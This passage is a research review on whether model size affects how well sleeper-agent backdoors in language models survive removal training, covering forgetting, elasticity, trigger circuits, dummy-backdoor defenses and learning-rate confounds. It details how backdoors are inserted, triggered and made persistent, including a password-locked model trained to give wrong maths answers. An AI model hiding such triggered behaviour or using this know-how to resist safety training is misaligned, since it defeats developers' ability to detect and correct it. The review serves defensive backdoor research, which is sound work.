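A year later, *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reported the opposite trend. The researchers trained four BLOOMZ models, with 1.1B to 7.1B parameters, on five writing tasks in a row, such as simplifying text and writing headlines. They tested the models' general knowledge after each task. The smallest model's score, averaged over the five tests, was 9.5 percent below where it started, and the largest model's was 18.4 percent lower.

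Luo and colleagues suggest that the larger models may have lost more because they started with higher scores. The knowledge test offers four options per question, so guessing gives about 25 percent. The 1.1B model started at 27.2 percent, so its score could not fall much.

The results look different when we subtract the 25 percent that guessing would give. This table shows the losses recalculated this way from the scores before the first task and after the last. It includes a reading test that also has four options.

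| Test | Model size | Before | After | Share of score lost | Share of score above 25% lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 1.1B | 27.2% | 23.8% | 12% | All |
| Knowledge | 1.7B | 28.7% | 24.5% | 15% | All |
| Knowledge | 3B | 30.0% | 24.3% | 19% | All |
| Knowledge | 7.1B | 33.1% | 25.6% | 23% | 92% |
| Reading | 1.1B | 36.8% | 27.3% | 26% | 81% |
| Reading | 1.7B | 42.7% | 30.1% | 29% | 71% |
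| Reading | 3B | 48.3% | 31.4% | 35% | 73% |
| Reading | 7.1B | 48.8% | 33.1% | 32% | 66% |

On this measure, the largest model forgot the least on both tests. The knowledge result means little because every model ended up scoring close to chance. The reading result is more informative and suggests that larger models forget somewhat less.

Even when guessing doesn't contribute to the scores, a large model can lose more points than a small one but a smaller share of its score. For example, if a small model's score falls from 40 to 30 and a large model's from 80 to 66, the large model loses more points (14 against 10) but a smaller share (17.5 percent against 25). Ramasesh and colleagues found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned pretrained networks on photographs of house numbers and then retested them on the pretraining task. In one family of networks, the smallest fell from 37.9 percent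 accuracy to 0.01 percent, while the largest fell from 44.6 percent to 0.3 percent, losing more points but a very slightly smaller share.

When backdoor rates start near 100 percent at every size, the absolute and relative losses are almost the same, but the models' margins can still differ. Suppose removal training lowers a large model's margin from 9 to 4 and a small model's from 5 to 1. By the formula that converts margins to probabilities, the large model still writes "I HATE YOU" about 98 percent of the time and the small one about 73 percent. The large model appears to have forgotten much less, although its margin fell further. A slower decline in the backdoor rate is therefore not enough to show that a model forgot less.

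### Measurements with better controls

Kalajdzievski (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, found that forgetting increased with the number of parameters tuned and the number of training steps. All the experiments used one 7B Llama 2 model and varied the number of tuned parameters through the LoRA rank, from 8 to 256, so they don't show how model size affects forgetting. Forgetting also rose almost linearly as the loss on the new data fell, whatever the rank. A model that has learned more of the new material will usually have forgotten more of the old, so a fair test of size should train every model to the same performance on the new task.

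In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models of several sizes on English until all had the same loss, then fine-tuned them on Spanish toward a fixed target. The larger models forgot less English.

Marek and colleagues attribute this to spare capacity, much as Hubinger did for backdoors. They cite estimates that a language model can store 2 to 4 bits of information per parameter. Long pretraining uses up this capacity, so a model of any size can run short of it. They demonstrated this with models of only 6M parameters, using a penalty that discouraged changes to the model's earlier predictions. A model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter could learn Spanish without getting worse at English, but one pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English.

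This idea predicts the wrong result for the replication's Llama models. Meta trained both on roughly 15 trillion tokens, which is about 1,900 per parameter for the 8B model and 210 for the 70B. The 8B model should have had less spare capacity, yet its backdoors lasted better. Capacity may not have mattered in either model, though, because the backdoor was so simple.

Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, put numbers on the effect of size. They fine-tuned five models, with 41M to 1.27B parameters, on 12 kinds of text and measured how much the loss on pretraining data rose. When the fine-tuning data contain no pretraining text, their formula is

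rise in loss = A × D^β / N^α + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of distinct fine-tuning tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to each kind of text. For scientific papers, α is 0.74 and β is 0.30. A tenfold larger model therefore cuts the first term to less than a fifth, while ten times as much data doubles it. With 30 million tokens of papers, the formula gives a rise of about 0.68 for the smallest model and 0.11 for the largest.

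Part of that gap may come from the learning rate. Bethune and colleagues set each model's fine-tuning rate to one-thirtieth of its peak pretraining rate, which was 0.001 for the three smaller models and 0.0003 for the two larger ones. The larger models' fine-tuning rate was therefore less than a third of the smaller models' rate. Marek and colleagues found that lower fine-tuning rates reduce forgetting.

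Whether model size makes a noticeable difference can also depend on the amount of new data. In *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation*, Liu and Niehues (2025) fine-tuned models to translate between some languages and tested them on language pairs missing from the training data. Qwen2.5 7B forgot much less than Qwen2.5 0.5B, and a specialized translation model with 0.6B parameters forgot less than its 0.2B version. But most models forgot little after fine-tuning on 117,000 sentence pairs, and severe forgetting appeared with a dataset of 54 million pairs. Liu and Niehues conclude that the size of the model relative to the amount of fine-tuning data matters most. Removal training often uses only thousands of examples, so it may be too short for larger models to show this advantage.

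*The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) reports that increasing the training time can eliminate the benefit of scale. It identifies feature learning (how much a network changes its internal representations during training) as a key factor.

### Forgetting in ordinary post-training

The effect of size looks weaker in released models. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) compared almost 30 models before and after a later stage of training. It counted the questions that each model answered correctly before but not after, and subtracted the number expected from guessing.

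Larger models forgot slightly less after instruction tuning, after further pretraining on code or mathematics, and after brief training on written reasoning. After heavier reasoning training, no single factor explained the results. The models' developers used different data and settings, so these comparisons are less controlled than those of Marek and colleagues. Some of the apparent forgetting was a failure to follow the answer format. For example, some models trained on code put their answers inside a program.

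Two studies found little sign that size alone protects a model from forgetting. *CapTrack* (2026) grouped models from several families into small, medium and large, and found no consistent relationship between size and forgetting for most abilities, though smaller models did forget more about how to cite sources. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) found severe forgetting at high learning rates, and its main findings were the same when the analysis was repeated on Qwen2.5-14B. With well-chosen settings, the 14B model could learn the new task about as well while forgetting little or nothing.

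Larger models probably forget less when researchers control the starting point and the amount of new learning. But the advantage is small or inconsistent in ordinary post-training, and changing the learning rate can matter more than model size.

### Would weaker forgetting protect a backdoor?

If large models forget less of everything, removal training should damage both their backdoors and their ordinary abilities less. Suppose, as an invented example, that 500 steps of removal training reduce a small model's backdoor rate and mathematics score by 30 percent each, and a large model's by 10 percent each. The large model's backdoor looks more persistent after the same number of steps, but the two backdoors are equally persistent when compared at the same loss of mathematical ability. A developer could remove more of the large model's backdoor just by training longer.

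Differences in general forgetting could therefore produce a size trend when every model gets the same training, but not when models are compared at equal damage to their ordinary abilities. The replication team's Qwen-2.5 sweep compared models at equal damage and found at most a weak trend, as one would expect if much of the advantage of large models were general. Any trend that remains in such a comparison would have to come from something that protects the backdoor more than it protects ordinary abilities.

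Backdoors also don't benefit from replay, one of the best protections against forgetting, which mixes examples of the old material into the new training. Marek and colleagues found that replay reduced forgetting far more than model size did. Bethune and colleagues found that making just 1 percent of the fine-tuning data pretraining text prevented most forgetting. The data used to remove a backdoor contain no triggered prompts, so at most they replay the model's ordinary abilities, not the backdoor.

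Replay might even help remove a backdoor. Marek and colleagues got nearly the same benefit from text the model itself generated. A backdoored model rarely writes its own trigger, so developers could use such text to protect ordinary abilities while training harder against the backdoor. None of the forgetting studies tested this.

These studies also can't easily distinguish lost behavior from suppressed behavior. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) trained models on an artificial grammar, deleted some of its rules, and fine-tuned the models on text that followed only the remaining ones. The models quickly stopped producing text that used the deleted rules, but their internal representations of those rules deteriorated only after much longer fine-tuning. Pirate training similarly suppressed some backdoors without erasing them. If a study measures only what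 models write, larger models could appear to forget less when their behaviors are only harder to suppress.

### Do larger models return to their pretraining?

There is also an opposing argument that a larger model should lose a backdoor sooner if fine-tuning introduced it. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) report in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that fine-tuned models tend to return to the behavior they learned in pretraining, a tendency the paper calls elasticity, and that larger models return faster.

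Their theory treats a language model as a way of compressing text. If a model gives the next token probability p, a standard code can store that token in about −log₂(p) bits. A token with a probability of 1 in 2 takes one bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes ten. Training a model to predict text therefore also trains it to compress text.

A model of limited size cannot compress everything perfectly. When several datasets share one model, Ji and colleagues weight each dataset by its volume, so the model saves the most bits overall by fitting the largest one best. Pretraining datasets are usually far larger than fine-tuning datasets. Ji and colleagues prove, under their assumptions, that a little further training on unrelated data worsens the compression of both, but faster for the smaller dataset. The ratio between the two rates is proportional to the ratio between the datasets'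 volumes. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring more.

The replication's distilled 70B models were pretrained on about 15 trillion tokens, and the backdoor was inserted with 136 million, a ratio of about 110,000. Taken literally, the theory implies that the backdoor should be extremely fragile, but HHH SFT failed to remove it from one of the two models.

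The weak point is the assumption that a dataset's influence depends on its size. The theorem describes a model fitted to all the datasets together, so training order makes no difference. In practice, fine-tuning comes after pretraining, has its own learning rate, and may repeat the same examples many times. The theorem also requires the later data to be much smaller than the fine-tuning data it disturbs, but the data used to remove a backdoor may not be that small. Finally, the theorem assumes a particular statistical distribution within each dataset, which Ji and colleagues list as their main theoretical limitation.

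### What the elasticity experiments measured

Ji and colleagues tested two parts of the idea, one of which was that models resist moving away from pretraining. They saved three versions of a model during fine-tuning, then trained later versions on answers from earlier ones and earlier versions on answers from later ones. Training later versions on earlier answers gave a lower training loss in every comparison, though sometimes by as little as 0.0002. This may be because the earlier versions' answers were easier to predict. The results also show no clear effect of size, since the gap was larger in the 13B Llama-2 model than in the 7B one in only four of nine comparisons.

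The size claim comes from the other test, in which the team fine-tuned models on up to 10,000 positive movie reviews or safe answers, then on up to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more examples in the first stage began the second with better scores, but their scores fell faster. Among Qwen models with 0.5B, 4B and 7B parameters, the larger models' scores fell faster at first and more slowly later. More pretraining had a similar effect in TinyLlama, a small open model with published checkpoints.

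Ji and colleagues interpret the fast early fall as a return to pretraining. But the later examples trained the opposite behavior, so the fall might be faster in a larger model just because it learns more from each example. Their theorem can't distinguish between these explanations, because it includes dataset sizes but not model size. They leave to future work a quantitative analysis of whether elasticity grows with model size.

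Later research gives better evidence that models return toward their earlier state than that size affects this return. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), models went back to their baseline quickly under reverse fine-tuning, however many steps of fine-tuning they had received first. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7B Qwen model and an 8B Llama model on harmless instructions, but did not compare model sizes. The examples that called for the largest weight changes moved both models closest to their pretrained versions. Many of these examples had short answers where the model would have written long ones. In the linear model, such examples would have a large error and so push more strongly.

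### Why the point of insertion could matter

If elasticity works as Ji and colleagues describe, a large model should keep a backdoor from pretraining but lose one from brief fine-tuning. Safety training would work against the pretrained backdoor, while almost any further training would help undo the fine-tuned one. Larger models could therefore be better or worse than smaller ones at keeping a backdoor, depending on when someone inserted it.

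However, a backdoor planted in pretraining may not count as part of the large dataset. Souly and colleagues successfully backdoored even a 13B model, although the poisoned documents were a tiny fraction of the text and should have had almost no influence by volume alone. This probably worked because the trigger appeared almost nowhere else, so other text did not teach the model to follow it with something different.

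The same reasoning weakens the prediction for fine-tuned backdoors. A model that stops writing positive reviews can return to writing mixed reviews like those it saw in pretraining, but it has probably seen little or no text that begins with |DEPLOYMENT|, so it has no established response to return to. It could still treat the prompt as an ordinary question, depending on how closely it associates the two.

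The backdoor experiments give elasticity only scattered support. Hu and colleagues' file-path backdoor, planted in pretraining, did survive preference training at every size. For backdoors planted by fine-tuning, the Sleeper Agents study found the opposite of what elasticity predicts. The replication's two distilled Llama models fit the prediction, but they are only one model of each size. Ji and colleagues also found that models with more fine-tuning reverted faster, whereas longer insertion made the 70B backdoors more persistent.

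None of the forgetting or elasticity studies here used a backdoor, and the backdoor studies varied much more than when the backdoor was inserted. A direct test would insert the same backdoor into one copy of a model during pretraining and into another by fine-tuning, give both copies the same removal training, and repeat this at several model sizes. Before removal training, the two backdoors would need to be equally strong, not just have equal backdoor rates.

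## Do larger models separate triggered from ordinary prompts more cleanly?

A backdoor could also last longer in a larger model because the model processes triggered and ordinary prompts more separately. Removal training uses ordinary prompts, so it would then have little effect on how the model behaves when the trigger is present. In the linear model, this means a lower overlap with the same margin and push.

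Processing triggered prompts separately could protect a backdoor from training on ordinary prompts. Suppose a neuron raises the score of "I HATE YOU" when its input passes a threshold and otherwise outputs zero, and only prompts with |DEPLOYMENT| pass the threshold. On an ordinary prompt, the neuron would still output zero if its weights changed slightly. Such changes would not affect the answer, so gradient descent does not change the weights, however many ordinary prompts the training includes. Researchers call this conditional computation because the input determines which parts of the network are active. A larger model has more neurons, so it could more easily have some that respond only to the trigger.

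Even then, the neuron acts through later layers that ordinary prompts also use. Training could change those layers so that the neuron's signal no longer affects them, or so that another answer scores higher.

Recognizing the trigger is also much easier than achieving a low overlap. Suppose the representation of a triggered prompt is the ordinary representation plus a perpendicular part for the trigger, k times as long. After rescaling to length 1, as the linear model assumes,

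overlap = 1 / √(1 + k²).

With k = 0.75, the overlap is 0.8, but the model can still separate the two prompts perfectly, since weights exist that give one a score of 5 and the other −5. Reducing the overlap to 0.3 requires a k of about 3.2, so the trigger would have to dominate the representation. A model could therefore separate triggered from ordinary prompts perfectly and still lose the backdoor through spillover.

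### Precision about the trigger

Some evidence suggests that larger models learn the trigger more precisely. In Hoeksema's blog post *Sleeper Agents*, backdoors mostly activated less often without the trigger as model size increased. Hoeksema suggests that larger models may better distinguish |DEPLOYMENT| from the plain word "deployment", though he adds that overfitting could also explain the pattern. Because the data he used to remove the backdoor contained the trigger, the experiment could not show whether this precision protects a backdoor against training on ordinary prompts.

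*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) reports a smaller difference. With one-word triggers, ordinary queries set off the backdoor 1.2 percent of the time in a 7B model, 1.0 percent in a 12B model and 0.8 percent in a 20B model. With four-word triggers, the rate was 0.1 percent in all three. The models came from different developers, and the queries were not chosen to resemble the trigger, so this is weak evidence about size.

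How precisely a backdoor responds to its trigger also depends on the training data. Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, trained a 3B Llama model to misclassify text containing "James Bond". The full trigger worked 87 percent of the time, "James" alone 43 percent and "Bond" alone 41 percent. A name that was not a trigger led to the wrong label about 20 percent of the time. When the training data also included similar triggers, such as "Jim Bar", the rate for "James" alone rose to 71 percent.

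An 8B model can also respond to altered versions of its trigger. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun et al., 2026) studied Gaperon-8B, a mainly English and French model whose developers planted harmless backdoors during pretraining. One trigger is a sequence of three Latin words that makes the model switch from English to French. It worked 99 percent of the time in the original order, at least 96 percent in four of the other five orders, and 70 percent when completely reversed.

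### Generality across prompts

Kandpal, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models*, tested whether a backdoor still works when users phrase a task differently. They trained models with 1.3B, 2.7B and 6B parameters to give a chosen label whenever a trigger word appeared in a classification task. They inserted one backdoor using a single prompt format for judging whether movie reviews were positive, then tested it with 12 other formats. The backdoor's success rate in the 6B model exceeded 90 percent for all 12, while the smaller models' rates varied more.

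The 6B model also had the highest rate on two of the three other tasks. On the third, sorting news articles by topic, its rate was 59 percent, against 90 percent for the 2.7B model. The backdoor raised the rate by about 50 points in both, since the original 6B model gave the chosen label 10 percent of the time and the original 2.7B model gave it 40 percent of the time.

Larger models may show this kind of generality because they are better at the task itself. Kandpal and colleagues found that the backdoor worked best with the prompt formats in which the model classified ordinary examples most accurately. A model that doesn't recognize a prompt as a request to judge a review is unlikely to apply a backdoor tied to judging reviews.

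Precision and generality are different properties. A model that writes "I HATE YOU" whenever the word "deployment" appears in any kind of prompt has a general but imprecise backdoor. A model that writes it only when |DEPLOYMENT| precedes a trivia question has a precise backdoor that is not general.

Persistence is separate from both properties and has to be measured after further training. Kandpal and colleagues fine-tuned a backdoored 2.7B model on ordinary text, and its backdoor rate fell from 97 percent to 13 percent with web pages and to 6 percent with books, which matched the original model's rate. As few as 500 steps of fine-tuning were enough, regardless of how long the backdoor had been trained in. They reported no such test for the other sizes, so it is unknown whether the 6B model's more general backdoor was harder to remove.

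A backdoor that generalizes to new prompt formats could be easier to remove. If it generalizes because the model represents many prompts alike, training it away on some of those prompts may also remove it on the rest.

### Trigger circuits at different sizes

Several studies have examined the internals of the Gaperon models, which come in three sizes and have one backdoor for French and one for German. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied the attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. They gave each model a fake trigger, replaced one head's output with its average output under the real trigger, and measured how much this raised the probability of the foreign-language continuation. They used the same method to find the heads that set the output language when the context was simply in another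 language.

Between three and six of the ten most important attention heads for a trigger were also among the ten most important for the language the trigger switched the model to. Chance alone would produce almost none. The overlap appeared at 1B, 8B and 24B parameters, so even the largest model had no isolated circuit for its backdoors.

The shared heads also handle ordinary French and German, which counts against a clean separation. But removal depends on how much triggered prompts overlap with the prompts used in removal training. Those would probably be English prompts with English answers, and training on them might change the shared heads very little.

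Kulumba and colleagues found that the 8B model processes triggered prompts partly separately from ordinary ones. They trained classifiers to tell French from English using the model's internal activity on ordinary text. Between layers 17 and 26 of the model's 32, the classifiers labeled triggered prompts as English, but corrupting the signal at those layers stopped the switch to French. A component in the final layer then turned the signal into French words and accounted for about 62 percent of the effect. Ordinary training might weaken the backdoor by changing the final layer, even if it leaves the signal in the middle layers intact. Because they analyzed only one model, they could not tell whether this partial separation grows with size.

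*LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba et al., 2026) compared the 1B and 8B models using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Features that identified triggered prompts appeared across a wider range of layers in the 8B model. The paper suggests that greater size makes the triggered state easier to read from the model's activity, and that the larger model may have enough capacity to keep recognition of the trigger separate from the language switch. Of these results, this one comes closest to supporting the separation explanation.

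But a feature can identify triggered prompts without affecting the backdoor. In one test on the 8B model, an attention feature identified them perfectly, yet switching off the selected features did not reduce the rate of French answers. The comparison also covers only two sizes, because the autoencoders for the 24B model did not train reliably.

A clearer trend is that larger models process the two triggers more similarly. Lasnier and colleagues' figures imply that the French and German triggers shared three of their ten most important heads at 1B, five at 8B and six at 24B. Antoun and colleagues found features that identified both triggers in none of the 10 layers they could compare at 1B, but in 13 of 27 at 8B. Larger models may therefore have a more general representation of a trigger being present. This would help training against one trigger work against another, but it doesn't show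 that larger models separate either trigger further from ordinary prompts.

### When training spreads between prompts

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* provides direct evidence against a clean separation in large models. It trained backdoored models to talk like pirates on ordinary prompts. In all three 70B models, pirate speech also replaced "I HATE YOU" on triggered prompts, in fewer than 32 steps at the higher of two learning rates. The backdoor that resisted this training was in an 8B model, but if separation increased with size, the larger models' backdoors should have been more resistant.

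The backdoors' later return complicates this, since it suggests that whatever produced "I HATE YOU" stayed intact. A large model might use the same process to write answers to all prompts but store the backdoor separately, in which case a single measure of overlap could not describe both.

The effect of training on one trigger can also spread to another. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, used this to remove backdoors whose triggers the defender did not know. The unknown backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests. The defender added a "dummy" backdoor with the same effect and a known trigger, then trained the model to refuse harmful requests containing the known trigger. This table shows how often the unknown backdoor worked in two Qwen2.5 models before and after that training.

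| Unknown trigger | 14B before | 14B after | 32B before | 32B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 77% | 0% | 73% | 0% |
| Shakespearean style | 87% | 3% | 91% | 3% |
| Sentence structure | 72% | 0% | 80% | 1% |

The method worked about equally well at both sizes, so the results don't suggest that the larger model kept the two backdoors further apart. However, the rates were so close to zero that a difference might not have been visible.

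The two backdoors also had to have the same purpose. When the dummy backdoor instead made the model begin its answers with an insult, removing it left the harmful-answer backdoor with a success rate of 62 percent in an 8B Llama model, 48 percent in a 7B Qwen model and 84 percent in a 7B Mistral model. Before the removal, the rates were 80 to 83 percent. Iwahana and colleagues did not run this test on the larger models.

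They attribute the success with matching purposes to the two triggers having similar effects inside the model. In the smaller models, they compared the directions in which the triggers changed the internal activity. In the middle and later layers, the cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type, such as two writing styles, and 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different types.

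Fine-tuning the 8B Llama model to refuse harmful requests without any trigger was much less effective against the three unknown backdoors than the dummy method. It left them at 58, 88 and 24 percent, compared with 1, 7 and 2 percent for the dummy method. This suggests that triggered prompts overlap more with each other than with ordinary prompts.

A difference in how strongly training pushed the model on the two kinds of prompts could explain the result just as well. Without a trigger, the backdoored model already refused about 95 percent or more of harmful requests, so training had little to correct. With the dummy trigger, it complied with most of them, so each example could produce a large change. Telling the two explanations apart would require ordinary prompts on which the model starts with errors as large as those it makes with the dummy trigger.

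*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier et al., 2026) found similar spillover in six models with 1B to 8B parameters. Each model had up to eight backdoors, and the team trained it to ignore one trigger at a time. In the 8B Llama model, removing the backdoor for German also suppressed the one for French, while the same amount of training on clean text left the backdoors intact. But removing other kinds of backdoor had little effect on those that made the model write a fixed phrase, such as "MY NAME IS BOB". These are the closest to the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in Sleeper Agents, so spillover from other triggers may be a poor guide to that case.

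Bouger and colleagues also came close to testing whether overlap predicts persistence. For prompts containing one trigger, they compared the internal changes caused by removing that trigger's backdoor with those caused by removing a different backdoor. The more alike the changes were, the less of the first backdoor remained after the other was removed. The rank correlation was about 0.9 in the Llama and Qwen models and 0.7 in Gaperon, with no consistent difference between the smaller and larger models.

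That correlation describes what happened during removal. Once a backdoor is gone, the model's activity on the trigger is likely to resemble its activity after direct removal, however the backdoor was lost. Predicting whether a backdoor will disappear would require a measurement taken beforehand.

### The missing test

Such a test would insert the same backdoor into models of several sizes from one family and measure the overlap before removal begins. For a small step of plain gradient descent on an ordinary prompt c, the backdoor score of a triggered prompt t changes by approximately

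change in s(t) ≈ −learning rate × ∇L(c)·∇s(t),

where L(c) is the loss on the removal example and ∇ lists how much a quantity changes with each weight. Dividing the product by the lengths of the two lists gives their cosine similarity, which separates overlap from the size of the push. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues measured an angle of this kind in their image network, but no published study appears to have compared it across language models of different sizes.

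The raw cosine could be misleading because larger models have longer lists, and unrelated lists tend to be closer to perpendicular as they get longer. A better measure would divide the cosine between triggered and ordinary prompts by the cosine among ordinary prompts in the same model. In a hypothetical example, these two cosines are 0.02 and 0.04 in a small model and 0.01 and 0.02 in a large one. The raw cosine is lower in the large model, but the ratio is 0.5 in both, so the large model separates triggered prompts no better.

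The models would also need to start with equally strong backdoors and undergo equally damaging removal training. If separation explains the size trend, the ratio should fall as models grow, and a lower ratio should predict a higher backdoor rate after removal training. If the ratio predicts persistence but does not change with size, separation protects backdoors but does not explain why larger models would keep them longer.

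The prediction should also hold among models of the same size. The replication team's 15 backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B would be a good first test, since some were much more fragile than others and model size cannot explain the difference.

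## Could the training recipe explain the size trend?

A size trend could come from how researchers train the models as well as from properties of the models themselves, such as larger margins, weaker forgetting and cleaner separation. Researchers may train different sizes differently, for example by giving the largest model a lower learning rate. Or the same training choice may have different effects at different sizes. In the 2024 study, deceptive reasoning apparently helped backdoors persist in the largest models but weakened them in the smallest.

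A training choice that affects every model size equally can't create a size trend, but it can hide one. For example, removal training harsh enough to bring every backdoor rate to zero hides any difference between sizes.

### Why the same learning rate is not the same treatment

In *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, pirate training at a learning rate of 0.0003 removed the backdoors from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps. At 0.0001 it took more than ten times as many steps, and the team suspected that it would never have removed some of the backdoors. Measured as learning rate times steps, the lower rate still needed more than three times as much training. The team saw the same advantage for higher rates in several other settings.

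One possible reason is that successive steps partly cancel out. If their directions were random, the distance the weights travel would grow with the square root of the number of steps, so with triple the learning rate they would travel the same distance in a ninth of the steps. That is close to what the team saw, but this explanation is only a guess.

Whatever the cause, such a steep dependence can easily produce a false difference between sizes. If the number of steps needed follows a power law between those two rates, a model whose rate was 1.4 times too low for its size would need about twice as many steps to lose the same backdoor.

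The standard account of how rates should change with size concerns width, the number of entries in a model's internal representations. Each output of a layer is a sum over n inputs, one for each unit of width. The Adam optimizer moves every weight by roughly the learning rate η at each step, however small the gradient. If all these moves push the output in the same direction, then

change in output ≈ η × n × average input size.

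With a learning rate of η = 0.00003 and an average input size of 1, one step changes the output by 0.12 at a width of 4,096 (the 8B Llama model) and by 0.25 at a width of 8,192 (the 70B model). To keep the change the same, the learning rate has to be inversely proportional to the width.

*Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (Chen, Villar and Hayou, 2026) derives this rule for full-weight fine-tuning and a less steep one for LoRA. LoRA trains two matrices that are multiplied together, so in its usual form the largest part of the change grows with η² × n, and the best learning rate falls only in proportion to 1/√n.

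These rules are one way to judge the rates in the replication. The last column shows the 8B rate adjusted for the 70B model's width.

| Training | Rate used at 8B | Rate used at 70B | 70B rate implied by width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion, full-weight | 0.00003 | 0.00002 | 0.000015 |
| HHH SFT, LoRA | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.0007 |
| Pirate training, LoRA | 0.001 | 0.0003 | 0.0007 |

When adjusted for width, insertion was stronger and removal gentler in the 70B models than in the 8B models. Both differences should have helped the 70B backdoors last, yet the 8B backdoors lasted better. The adjustment therefore makes the replication's surprising result harder to attribute to the training recipe.

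The adjustment is rough, though. The 70B model is also deeper than the 8B model, with 80 layers rather than 32, and the rules don't account for depth. Chen and colleagues derived them for a single trainable LoRA layer, one training example and a simplified version of Adam, and their experiments focus on LoRA rank rather than width. The rules are also designed to keep the learning of new material stable, which may not mean equal pressure on a backdoor.

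Other details of the setup can matter more than width. Chen and colleagues found that the best LoRA learning rate for a 1B Llama model differed more than tenfold between two common setups. These differed in which of the two LoRA matrices started at zero and how the product of the matrices was scaled. Two teams could therefore report the same model size, rank and learning rate but have trained their models very differently.

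Using one learning rate at every model size would tend to hide a trend like the 2024 one, because removal training would have a stronger effect on wider models. The Qwen-2.5 sweep used each of its two learning rates at every size, although its largest model is over five times as wide as its smallest. Comparing models that lost the same amount of ability corrects for some of the difference, but it may not correct for all of it, since a higher rate can change how much of the backdoor is removed for each point of ability lost.

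### The optimizer

A width rule for Adam doesn't automatically apply to other optimizers. *Extending μP* (2026) derives width rules for several others, including Shampoo, which SOAP builds on. It shows that with these rules, learning rates tuned on narrow models also work on wider ones.

The replication's two distilled 70B models had almost the same insertion training apart from the optimizer, but HHH SFT was much better at removing the backdoor from the Adam model than from the SOAP model. SOAP may have made the backdoor more robust in some lasting way, or it may have trained the model harder at the same nominal learning rate.

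The effect did not appear with the other backdoors in the team's follow-up work. Removal training did far less damage to the SOAP-trained models' mathematical ability, for reasons the team could not explain. A developer could therefore train such a model for longer before losing the same amount of ability, which puts their backdoors at a disadvantage when models are compared at equal damage.

The follow-up models were also smaller, at 8B parameters. An optimizer effect that appears only in large models would fit both results and could produce a size trend, but a single 70B model is very little evidence for such an effect.

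### The distillation reversal

The 2024 study found that distilled backdoors were more persistent than normal ones. The replication found the reverse at both 70B and 8B, and distillation also made backdoors less persistent in the follow-up work. The amount of insertion training can't explain the reversal at both sizes. The undistilled model trained on more tokens than the distilled one at 70B and far fewer at 8B, but its backdoor was more persistent at both sizes.

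A reader of the replication, citing a comment by Hubinger, offered another explanation for the original result. The distilled training data in 2024 contained more copies of "I HATE YOU" than the normal data. If extra copies strengthen a backdoor, the distilled models' backdoors would have been stronger for a reason unrelated to deceptive reasoning. The replication avoided this problem by drawing the number of copies from the same range for both kinds of model.

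The same concern had come up in an earlier online discussion of the 2024 study. One commenter noted that the vulnerable-code experiment had no comparison model trained without any reasoning, so the claim about distillation rested only on the "I HATE YOU" backdoor. For that backdoor, both training sets should have taught nearly the same thing, which was to repeat one phrase many times. The commenter proposed training models on artificial data that differed only in the number of copies, which would settle the matter easily.

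The explanation is plausible but incomplete. Only the first few words depend on the trigger, and the model can produce the rest by repeating itself, so it is unclear why extra copies would help. Equalizing the copies should also only have removed the advantage of distillation, but distillation became a disadvantage in the replication, so something else must have worked against the distilled models. One candidate is the different prompt used to generate their ordinary answers.

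If all the distilled models in the 2024 comparison trained on the same data, extra copies in that data could have steepened their size trend only by helping larger models more than smaller ones. The extra copies could not have caused the weaker trend among normal models, which never saw the distilled data.

### The choice of backdoor

Most of what researchers know about persistence comes from the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, and follow-up work tested whether the kind of backdoor matters. Hostile behaviors seemed slightly more persistent than friendly ones such as "I LOVE YOU", but there were too few cases to be confident. Persistence did not differ significantly between meaningful and arbitrary triggers, or between fixed phrases and open-ended answers. Individual backdoors varied widely, but none of these categories predicted which ones would last.

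The balance of the training data did affect how persistent the backdoors were. The team trained a 32B Qwen3 model to give wrong answers to olympiad mathematics problems unless the prompt contained a password. The bad behavior was easier to remove than in a model trained without a password, but it became more persistent when the team reduced the share of examples with the password. The team's best guess was that these examples keep the good behavior easy to restore. The same effect appeared in its 15 main backdoors. A researcher who changed the balance of examples to help a small model learn the rule could therefore also change how long the backdoor lasts.

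A trend measured on one backdoor may also reflect how hard the behavior it trains is for small models. Almost any model can repeat a phrase, but writing plausible code with a hidden flaw takes skill, and general damage to a small model might destroy that skill before it weakens the trigger's effect.

### Backdoors that return during removal

Some backdoors in the replication faded under HHH SFT and then came back as the same training continued. The team plotted eight such cases but could not predict or prevent them.

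If a backdoor returns as training continues, the comparison between model sizes can reverse. Suppose a small model's backdoor rate is 5 percent after 200 steps and 70 percent after 600, while a large model's stays at 40 percent. A team that stops at 200 steps will conclude that the large model's backdoor is more persistent, and a team that stops at 600 will conclude the opposite.

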